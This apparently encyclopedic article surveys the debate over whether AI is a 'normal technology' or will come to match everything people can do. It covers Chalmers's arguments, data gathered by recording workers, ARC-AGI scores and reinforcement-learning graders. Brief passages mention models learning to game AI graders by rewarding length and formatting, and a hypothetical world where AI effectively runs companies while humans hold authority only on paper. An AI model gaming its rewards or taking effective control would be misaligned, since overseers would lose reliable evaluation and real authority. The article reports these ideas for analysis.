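# "AI as normal technology" and the question of whether AI can match everything people can do

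## What the two sides claim

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) is comparable to electricity and the internet. On this view, AI will change a great deal, but the change will take decades and people will stay in control of it. Critics reply that AI may one day be able to do every job, including the new jobs it creates, which no earlier technology could do. Both sides expect large effects, but they disagree about how far AI's abilities will reach, whether human work would survive if AI could do all of it, and how quickly any of this would happen.

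Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, named the view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which AI agents outdo people at virtually every task within two years. Commentators have paired the two ever since, though the timing was a coincidence. A year later, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treated "is AI normal?" as the question underlying all the others.

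### The normal technology thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" broadly, to include general-purpose technologies, which people use across most of the economy, such as steam power, electricity and computing. They want people to stop treating AI as a separate species with powers and purposes of its own.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses its title as a description, a prediction and a prescription. It describes current AI as a tool and argues that comparing it to a human mind does little to explain its effects on society. It predicts that those effects will follow the pattern of earlier technologies and take decades. It also says that people should treat AI as something they can and should keep control of, and argues that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

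The prediction depends on separating what AI can do from what people do with it. A new capability in a laboratory changes the economy through diffusion, the social process by which people and organisations take up a technology and reorganise around it. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station; the gains came once they had redesigned their factories to suit it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern, with several stages that each have a speed limit.

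"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI: specifying what it should do, monitoring it, and stepping in when it fails. The paper compares this shift to the Industrial Revolution, before which most jobs were manual labour, and accepts that it would redefine work almost completely.

Critics sometimes overlook the limits of "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor present it as their median outcome, attach no probabilities, and leave out military AI. They also do not claim to know what comes after the world of advanced AI they describe, and they compare predicting it to predicting computers at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution. Their thesis about the coming decades could therefore be correct even if AI eventually matched everything people can do.

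Later versions have made the claim more abstract. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reduced it to a causal account: benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, a long chain of steps separates capability from effect, and many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who shares this account subscribes to the thesis, whatever effects they expect. They admitted that many readers find the thesis almost tautological.

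They also split the thesis into an economic half and a safety half. The economic half, which bears on jobs, is that better capability will not by itself remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety half is that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. A reader can accept either half alone, and the economic one seems to have won more agreement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the latest statement of the thesis, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still argue that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology, and that the speed of human and organisational change will hold back its effects more than the speed of technical progress will.

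### Is "normal" the right word?

A "normal" future could still be strange. In a 2025 conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra described a world in which companies cannot compete unless they hand high-level strategy to AI, so that people are chief executives on paper while AI makes all the decisions. Asked whether things were going that way, Narayanan answered, "I think we're definitely headed for that world." He added that it would come gradually, over decades, and compared it to the way no company today could compete without internet access.

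Some readers think "normal" is the wrong word for AI that could make most of the decisions at a large firm. Such a system would seem to need something close to the breadth of a human mind, and people have never built anything like that before. The internet, for example, never set a company's strategy. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution also looks weak on this view. When engines replaced muscle, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines took over mental work as well. A partial answer is that a chief executive might defer to many separate systems, each good at one kind of decision, so none of them would need to be general. Even then, the office would look much the same as it would with a single general system.

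Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the guide that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They conceded that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, except that it would not have signalled their opposition to treating AI as an exception. They recommend that people treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and are not sorting inventions into normal and abnormal ones. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said more bluntly that AI is not like a hammer or a toothbrush, and that its scale is that of the Industrial Revolution.

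Narayanan's reply to Cotra relies on jaggedness, meaning that AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a company is a bigger bundle. As AI takes over some of the tasks, people redefine the job around the ones it still does badly. The meaning of "running a company" would therefore keep changing, and AI would never quite be able to do all of it. This argument works as long as AI's abilities stay jagged, but it doesn't address the case where AI does every task in the bundle well. Narayanan told Cotra that a world of entirely AI-run companies is beyond what anyone can usefully reason about.

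By the 2026 keynote, Narayanan had taken a harder line. He said a future in which AI owns and runs companies, hiring and firing people, would be "already dystopian" whether or not the AI was aligned, and he wanted policy to prevent it. This is in tension with his earlier answer. The two positions are compatible if people keep ownership and final authority while taking AI's advice, but an executive who has to accept every recommendation to stay in business has that authority in name only. Keeping the future "normal" therefore depends partly on a political choice that Narayanan hopes societies will make. He and Kapoor acknowledge this, calling their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction.

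Other objections to the word "normal" are less about ability. In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Audrey Watters, in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), rejects the label from the opposite direction to most critics, as a story of inevitable progress that obscures questions of power.

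### The full-range view

The opposing position is that AI will eventually do everything a person can do, at least as well. The pseudonymous writer theahura (2026) states it most concisely, in *AI is not a normal technology*, and thinks whether it is true is the only fundamental disagreement left. On this view, generality is what would set AI apart from earlier technologies, though it may also matter whether AI is conscious, has sound goals or infringes copyright. The car transformed transport but had no obvious effect on how baristas make coffee. A machine that could do anything would affect the barista's job and whatever job the barista took next. On this account, the whole debate is about whether AI will keep acquiring abilities until it is no longer jagged, meaning good at some tasks and bad at others.

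People who hold the full-range view make claims of different strengths. The weakest is that full-range AI is possible in principle, because no human task requires something that only a biological brain can supply. That could be true without affecting the career of anyone now alive. A stronger claim is that such AI will eventually exist, because people have reason to build it and nothing will permanently stop them. The strongest is that it will exist soon.

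The two stronger versions are much older than today's chatbots. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces them through decades of writing about the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which technological progress outruns human understanding. It distinguishes writers who consider radical transformation inevitable, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, from those who consider it only likely, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom made the outcome conditional on current trends continuing and on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) being feasible. As a warning about predicting dates, the paper cites the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated in the 1900s from the growth of coal extraction and expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

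The best-known case for "soon" relies on a mechanism as well as a trend. In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor for the AI Futures Project, the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that within two to ten years AI would enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the models at the end of that loop would be capable enough to make any present-day list of things AI cannot do irrelevant. In the September 2026 essay, theahura argues only that nobody has given a good reason why AI could never do some particular thing, and that the burden of proof has moved to those who say it can't. This argument supports "eventually" much better than it supports any date.

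Versions of the claim also differ in whether they cover physical work. The version from theahura does, on the grounds that money is pouring into robotics and manual jobs won't be safe from automation. Other writers mean only mental work. The usual term for the goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), doesn't make clear whether physical work counts. Narayanan sorts definitions of AGI into two groups. The first defines it as AI that resembles people across a range of mental abilities. The second defines it as AI that can do economically valuable tasks, and the version in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is a single system able to do all of them. A system could meet the first definition without doing any physical work, while the second, if "all" is taken literally, includes jobs such as roofing and nursing.

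Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that once machines do a task cheaply, its value falls, and people turn to other tasks, which then become the valuable ones. The tasks covered by the economic definition, "all economically valuable tasks," therefore change as AI advances.

In his keynote, Narayanan distinguishes four things that people tend to conflate when they talk about AGI: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence. He argues that none of them implies any of the others. He agrees that AGI is already here in one sense, because existing models could transform the economy without further improvement if organisations had a couple of decades to adapt.

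### Where each side locates the disagreement

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, though they are commonly misread as predicting that progress will stall. Interest in the essay surged in 2025, when many people found OpenAI's new model GPT-5 disappointing, and Narayanan and Kapoor told these new sympathisers that they might have misunderstood it. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view.

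That makes the thesis hard to refute but also hard to test. If laboratory results count neither for nor against it, only evidence from workplaces and institutions can settle the matter, and that evidence accumulates slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor do allow one exception, recursive self-improvement. In the body of the guide, they hold that their account applies even to self-improving AI because the bottlenecks are external, but in a footnote they grant that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. By July 2026, Narayanan had moved this proviso to the opening of his talk, where he said the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and gave recursive self-improvement as the example.

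Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will rise, but this doesn't commit them to the view that AI can match everything people can do. They doubt that AI working alone will meaningfully outperform people who use AI, except on relatively few tasks. In the keynote, Narayanan judged humanlike AI to be a very long way off.

Participants disagree about what the central question is. For theahura, it is how much AI will be able to do. Alexander thinks it is recursive self-improvement, and was surprised to find so little about it in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that his cruxes were quite different from theirs and declined to answer him point by point, though they were then working with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement of common ground. In *ai is not normal technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the question is whether AI might change what it means to be human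 more than any earlier technology. Someone could believe this and still agree with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect about the pace of adoption.

Fisher and Severini, writing shortly before the essay appeared, thought such disputes were mostly philosophical. In their view, people start from different assumptions about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time frame a prediction should cover and how technology develops in the long run, and technical expertise does little to settle these differences. This seems right about the distant claims but less so about the near-term ones, since researchers can measure how well AI does a given task this year.

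The two sides also classify views about AI differently. theahura places them on a single line, from AI that can do little to AI that can do everything. Kapoor and colleagues use two axes, one for how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society and one for how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capability and effect. They place themselves high on both. They place the belief that superintelligence will sweep every bottleneck aside, which they call technological determinism, high on the first and low on the second. The second axis allows for someone who expects AI to match every human ability and also expects the consequences to take most of a century. On theahura's line, that person would be in the same place as Alexander.

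### Coverage, replacement and speed

Much of the confusion clears once one splits the dispute into three questions.

One question is about coverage, the share of human tasks, cognitive and physical, that AI can do at least as well as people. On the full-range view, coverage will reach 100 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor are open to the possibility that AI will one day do everything people do today, but they deny that this would make human labour superfluous, because people would have moved on to other tasks, some of which do not exist yet. theahura replies that AI could do those as well. The two sides are closer than they sound on present-day tasks, and they disagree mostly about the tasks people will take up later.

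Replacement means that AI actually takes over work from people, not just that it can do the work. To get from full coverage to a world without jobs, theahura must also assume that AI will end up doing any job it does better than a person. That may well be true, but it depends on employers, customers and laws, so no measurement of AI's abilities can establish it. Anyone who disputes this assumption can accept everything theahura says about capability and still expect people to have jobs.

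Another question is how long the change would take once AI is able to bring it about. Here too, people may be timing different events. In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra noticed that he was thinking about when the last job would disappear, which depends on the most cautious hospitals and law firms, while she was thinking about when the first explosive consequences would appear, perhaps from harmful uses that no regulator restrains. An estimate of decades for his event is compatible with an estimate of a few years for hers.

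Whether AI can do all the tasks in a job and whether a person still holds that job are separate questions. Suppose an accountant reconciles ledgers, prepares tax returns, counts stock in a client's warehouse, advises on which risks are worth taking and signs the accounts. Suppose AI, with a robot for the warehouse, comes to do all of this at least as well as she does. Coverage of her job is then complete. She may still be employed because the law requires a human signature, because clients want a person they can hold responsible, or because her work has become instructing and checking the systems that do the rest.

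Someone else might think those reasons are too weak to last and expect firms to stop using accountants, but only after thirty years, because it will take that long for companies to sort out their old records, regulators to rewrite their rules and senior partners to retire. This person accepts that AI can do everything accountants do and that it will replace them, but not that it will do so quickly.

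Even if AI never matches everything people can do, its effect on jobs could still be large and fast. An accountant's work in the warehouse or with difficult clients might always be beyond it. But if AI does ledgers and tax returns well enough, and those fill most of the week, a firm with ten accountants could decide within a year or two that it needs only three.

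## Why AI might come to match everything people can do

The oldest argument that AI could match everything people can do starts from a person who already does the work, such as the accountant. The case can't rest on a working AI system, because nobody has built one that does all of an accountant's work.

### The existence argument

People use their brains and bodies to reconcile ledgers and count stock, and as far as biologists can tell, brains and bodies work through ordinary physical processes. If one physical system can do this work, it is hard to see why people could never build another that can.

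The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave this thought two careful forms. One relies on emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level.
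4. So, unless something stops them, there will be AI of at least human level before long.

Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be a machine. The second premise follows if computers can simulate microscopic physical processes to any desired accuracy. The third is nearly true by definition.

The other form of the argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce something similar, and much faster.

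Several well-known objections concern what kind of machine the brain is. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that people surpass any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer could emulate human thought, because the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes, since the argument that AI could match people doesn't depend on a conventional computer.

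The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. That seems the right measure for a dispute about work, since a client who wants a tax return needs it to be correct, whether or not the system that prepared it experiences anything. theahura complains that people pressed to name something AI can never do end up with dreaming or loving, which matter little in work such as finance.

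That leaves the possibility that something non-physical helps to run the brain and that nobody can reproduce it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is non-physical, but he finds little evidence for this stronger claim, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled. Someone could also reply to the evolutionary version of the argument that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, so people won't find such a machine even though one is possible.

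Chalmers's argument is strong within its scope, but it leaves most of the practical questions open. By "before long" he meant within centuries. In 2010 he estimated that human-level AI had a better than even chance of arriving before 2100, but said it would be surprising within three decades. He doubted that programmers would reach it by writing out the rules themselves, but he did not rule out emulation, artificial evolution or machine learning. The argument also leaves out cost. An emulated accountant that used as much electricity as a small town would prove the argument right, but it would be too expensive to replace a human accountant.

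AI could also reach human level without being able to do everything people can do. Chalmers defines human-level AI as at least as intelligent as an average person, and an average person can't audit a company or remove an appendix. To close this gap, he argues that engineers can usually improve whatever method they used to build a system, so AI should pass the most intelligent human fairly soon after it reaches the average one. Brain emulation is an exception, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Engineers could still copy the best auditor and the best surgeon, which would be enough to match people, though not to surpass them.

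### The recorded-work argument

theahura's essay supplies a method. If AI can't do some task, a company can pay enough people to let it record them doing the task, and add the recordings to the next round of training. theahura thinks this works even for the job of managing other AIs.

In its simplest form, the procedure records work as a long series of pairs, each made up of what the worker saw and what the worker did next. Engineers train a model to predict what the worker did from what the worker saw. They then connect the model to a mouse and keyboard, or to a robot, so that it can carry out the actions it predicts.

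The argument has three premises: companies can record people doing any paid task, the recordings contain what a model needs to learn the task, and a model trained on enough recordings becomes at least as good as the people in them. If all three are true, AI can learn every paid task.

The first premise has the best evidence, because companies were collecting such recordings throughout 2026. *De bär kameror på huvudet för att träna AI* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Indian barbers, tailors and domestic workers earn money by filming their work with cameras on their heads, and that technology companies buy the footage to train AI and develop robots. *Why people in LA are strapping cameras to their bodies* (The Star, 2026) describes people in Los Angeles who strap on phones to film their household chores, including whole families who signed up to supplement their income. A co-founder of Sunain,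 a start-up that collects such data and so has an interest in the market's growth, expects the work to become one of the world's biggest gig economies.

To collect examples of office work, OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI asked contractors to upload real files from past or current jobs, each with the request that had prompted it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. The companies preferred complex work that had taken a long time. According to the report, the files were for both training and evaluation, though evaluation alone would require far fewer of them.

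In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to capture their keystrokes, clicks and occasional images of their screens, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The data was meant to train the company's AI models, which apparently had trouble with dropdown menus. An internal memo told employees that they could improve the models "simply by doing their daily work".

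More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap the programme, and some feared that it would help to build their replacements. Meta suspended it after an engineer discovered that people across the company could read the data, including private conversations. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta has not explained whether it ever trained a model on the material. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had listed privacy among the things that would slow this kind of learning, and here it stopped a very rich company from recording its own workforce. This obstacle to collecting data quickly is hardly permanent, since Meta has left open the possibility of bringing the programme back on a voluntary basis.

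The second premise is weaker. A contractor's files show what the manager asked for and what the contractor delivered, but not how the contractor did the work. Keystrokes show the steps an accountant took, but not why the accountant stopped at one figure and passed over a hundred others. A head camera shows a barber's hands but not how hard they press. One of the Los Angeles workers narrates his chores as he films them, which captures some of his reasoning, but people can't put everything they know into words.

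Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise this tacit knowledge, arguing that organisations never write down much of what they know, least of all in a form that a machine could learn from by watching. AI would therefore have to learn on the job in each industry, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation.

A defender of the recorded-work argument can reasonably reply that recordings are meant to capture what people can't write down. If an auditor's instinct changes what she does, the change will show up in the recordings, and with enough of them a model can learn the pattern without anyone describing it. But this works only if the recordings also contain whatever she was reacting to. If she distrusts a client because of something he said at an unrecorded lunch two years ago, her extra checks will look arbitrary.

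Feedback is a problem for the third premise. Copying people teaches a model to do roughly what they do, including their mistakes, and a small slip can put it in a situation that none of them faced. To become reliable, or better than the people it copies, it generally has to practise and find out how it did. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess this way in hours by playing against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but that it took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving the developers could risk in each round. In much professional work, the results themselves are slow to arrive. The accountant may not learn for years whether her advice on a risky investment was sound, and even then luck will have affected the result.

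Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a partial remedy to staff, in which agents do most of the work, people review it, and the agents learn from each point where someone felt the need to step in. The agents would get feedback within hours instead of waiting years for real-world results, but the feedback would be only as good as the reviewer's judgement.

Even if all three premises hold, AI that learned only from recordings would always lag behind people on new kinds of work, because somebody has to do a task before anyone can record it. This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep moving to tasks that don't exist yet. For the full-range view to hold, AI must be able to take up an unfamiliar task with little or no demonstration.

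### The generality argument

The generality argument is that AI can improve at many kinds of work at once, whereas inventors of earlier machines, such as the car in theahura's comparison, had to mechanise one kind at a time. Developers train one system on many unrelated tasks, and improving the system makes it better at a large number of them, including some that nobody had in mind. A new job will mostly recombine skills the system already has. If so, a job isn't safe merely because nobody has set out to automate it.

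Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this argument. They describe the history of computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do something new. With machine learning, programmers who could collect examples of a task no longer had to work out its logic. Large language models then made it almost trivial to build a translation tool.

"AI as Normal Technology" disagrees, on finished products, with the view that AI could come to match everything people can do. It argues that general methods have not removed the work of fitting AI to a particular use. Social media companies, for example, run their recommendation systems on increasingly general models but still surround them with about a million lines of hand-written code. This example is weaker now that AI can take on writing that code. Self-driving cars are a better example, because the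 consequences of errors on real roads held them back.

Chalmers raised a more basic difficulty in 2010, which is that abilities that go together in people might not go together in a machine. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so it seems natural to speak of general intelligence. He thought that, depending on how intelligence was measured, it might correlate well with the ability to calculate and less well with the capacity for wisdom.

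The ARC-AGI tests offer some evidence on this. François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised them to measure how well a system solves visual puzzles it has never seen, so that memorised knowledge is of little use. The first two versions consist of static puzzles. In the third, the system explores an interactive environment without being told the rules or the goal. The table gives selected scores from October and November 2026, taken from *Results* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

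| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |

The top two rows are about the best evidence for generality there is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model in the first row, worked out the rules of an unfamiliar environment and recorded them in its own shorthand. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. Nobody had trained it on recordings of people in those environments.

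The other rows give reason for caution. Inkling 2 Small comes within two points of the leaders on the first test but scores almost nothing on the third. Someone who had seen only its first score would have badly overestimated its abilities. Skill at one task does carry over to others in these systems, but it can stop abruptly at a point that isn't obvious in advance.

### The limits that fell

The last argument is that AI has repeatedly done things critics said it could not do, so it will probably do the rest. This record is the basis for theahura's claim about the burden of proof.

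AI has recently improved quickly on the ARC-AGI tests. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100 per cent. On ARC-AGI-2, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by the end of its 2025 contest scored 37.6 per cent. Less than a year later, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 per cent. Small teams made similar progress with programs that anyone can run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03 to 91.25 per cent in a year.

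The model that scored 100 per cent scored 70.3 per cent in ARC Prize's standard setup, a figure that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November. A setup, or harness, is the software around a model, which determines, among other things, what the model can remember from one step to the next. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 per cent in the official setup. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI complained that the test software threw away the model's private reasoning and cut off the earlier part of long sessions. ARC Prize replied that fair comparison requires the same conditions for every company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

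ARC Prize has since published results from both. Its standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long sessions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard setup, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with the adapted one, at a cost of $19,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for declaring the arrival of AGI based on the higher score.

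The standard score is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapted score seems more relevant to what AI can do, since the extra software provides a general kind of memory and contains no hints about the puzzles. A person who forgot their train of thought after every move would do badly too. But $19,000 is a lot to spend on puzzles that people can solve, so an AI that matches people may still not be worth hiring instead of them.

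Scores on tests of expert knowledge have also risen. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which Phan and colleagues published in early 2025, poses difficult questions from many disciplines, and the best model at the time scored 8 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent using tools.

The most striking cases came from mathematics. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, appeared in November 2026. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settled how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers must grow with their size. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* describes the result. In early December, GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional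 Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. No person had solved these problems, so there was no recording of a person solving them for AI to learn from, which shows that AI can do more than repeat what people have already shown it.

These achievements leave open whether AI can match people at everything. Each has an answer that someone can check, and in some of the mathematics a computer checked the main result. The achievements are all checkable partly because people can build a benchmark only where they can score the answers. The list of beaten benchmarks would therefore look much the same whether AI was on course to match people at everything or only at tasks that can be scored. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the model's ARC results impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real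 world.

Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar point about law, arguing that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the subject. AI would change the profession most by taking over work such as preparing legal filings, which has no single correct answer and involves strategy that good lawyers disagree about.

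They compare the history of AI testing to climbing a mountain with "false summits". When researchers reach what looked like the top, they discover what their test left out and see a higher peak behind it. For decades the field treated the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as its ultimate goal, assuming that any machine that passed would be humanlike in other important ways. Language models can now arguably pass it, but the assumption turned out to be wrong. Critics who then ask for a harder test are accused of moving the goalposts, but on this account they are only responding to what the earlier test turned out to have missed. The three versions of ARC-AGI fit this pattern well.

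The analogy explains why a perfect score doesn't mean that AI can do everything people can, but it is a much weaker reason to think that AI never will. Climbers who keep reaching false summits are still gaining height, and if the existence argument is right, there is a top to reach, at least for the things people can do today. But the climbers can't tell how far away it is. At the start of the field, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped to make significant progress in two months with ten people.

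The history of false summits also weakens theahura's demand that sceptics name something AI could never do. For seventy years, people have been bad at this because they kept choosing abilities that seemed to require all the others, which machines then acquired without the others. If sceptics now struggle to name a missing ability, there may be none, or people may notice it only after AI passes the next test, as happened with the Turing test.

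## Why AI might stop short

Something could stop AI from learning to do everything people can do, even if nobody can name a task that will always be beyond it. Sceptics have proposed several obstacles, some of which would last much longer than others. A proven mathematical impossibility would be permanent. People could overcome other obstacles, but only with a lot of money, time or risk. Still others may only reflect the training methods that companies currently use.

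### Work without an automatic check

AI's most striking recent successes, in mathematics and on benchmarks, came where a computer could check the answer. This is partly because of how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version of this procedure. The model makes sixteen attempts at one task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and an automatic grader runs the program's tests and gives each attempt a reward between 0 and 1. A training method called GRPO then subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If four attempts score 1 and twelve score 0, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. GRPO adjusts the model's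 weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the successful attempts more probable and the failures less probable. If all sixteen attempts score 0, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing.

The model can learn the task without demonstrations, but someone has to supply a grader that is cheap to run and hard to fool. Software tests and proof checkers come close. No similar grader exists for choosing a legal strategy, a research question or the opening of a novel. An editor can say which of two openings she prefers, but she is slow and expensive, and another editor may disagree. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan calls creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task", because researchers don't understand human creativity well enough to write a clear test for it.

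People who hold the full-range view can reply that AI can learn to do the grading. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how companies already pay workers to choose the best of several answers and use those choices in training. A second model can learn to predict the workers' choices and grade as many answers as the developers like.

Experts can also break a judgement into smaller questions. In the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tests AI on professional work, an AI grader checks submissions against 16,125 criteria, each stating one expected outcome and the evidence needed to confirm it. Such criteria make much professional work checkable, but the exam took more than fifty experts to build, and it misses any quality that nobody thought to write down.

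AI graders are also easier to fool than a proof checker. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, two long-standing critics of the idea of AGI, cite evidence that AI graders give higher scores for length, citations and formatting, whether or not the content is correct. A model trained on those scores will learn to write long, well-formatted answers. Landgrebe and Smith connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

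But people also learn taste and judgement without an automatic check. A young editor sees how readers and colleagues respond to her choices, and gradually learns to judge her own drafts. AI can learn from the judgements of anyone who can tell good work from bad, even if those judgements are slow and expensive to collect. If nobody can tell the difference, there is no standard by which AI falls short. The lack of an automatic check therefore doesn't seem to prevent AI from learning these skills, but it will make learning them slow and expensive for as long as AI needs far more feedback than an editor does.

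### Representations and learning on the job

Narayanan has also suggested that AI might be missing some of the representations people use. A representation is the form in which a mind or a program encodes a problem, and a good one can make a hard problem easy. For example, multiplying 48 by 27 is much easier in ordinary digits than in Roman numerals. Narayanan thinks AI has more or less caught up with people in the representations behind perception, but not in those behind reasoning and creativity.

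Following Chollet, he suggests that people build complex ideas from a few "atoms of meaning". The limits of human memory may help by forcing people to find compact representations. He thinks studies comparing the creativity of people and AI tend to miss this difference, because a model can make up for it by retrieving some of its many stored patterns.

People also improve their representations while they work on a problem. Someone who is stuck can sleep on it and return the next day much better at solving that particular problem, which Narayanan says today's AI can't do. He expected researchers in continual learning, the study of systems that keep learning as new tasks arrive, to be working on this, but most of them seemed to be trying to stop models from forgetting old facts and skills.

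Narayanan calls these ideas hypotheses and says they need testing. Some of his evidence is already dated. In July 2026 he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" that connect unrelated fields, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas. By early December, AI had settled long-standing problems in matrix multiplication and topology. His account could still hold if the proofs turn out to recombine known techniques on a huge scale, or if AI's creativity remains confined to fields with checkable answers. Even if he is right, he has described a weakness of current models and gives no reason why only a brain could form such representations.

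The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel made a related and more practical argument in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do simple jobs for his show, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten, which impressed him, but the models never got better. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked.

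Patel found that language models pick up his preferences during a session but lose them when it ends, and that a written summary leaves too much out. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by having a student try once, make a mistake and leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. Better notes would not help enough, because that student has never practised.

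Patel nevertheless gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as people do in any white-collar work, so he was arguing from the start that this ability would be delayed. In a December 2025 update for the Dwarkesh Podcast, copied in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he expected companies to release early versions of continual learning within a year, and human-level continual learning perhaps five to ten years after that. He also argued that companies' spending shows the ability is missing. They were paying for training environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel, which would be pointless if the models could soon learn such things at work.

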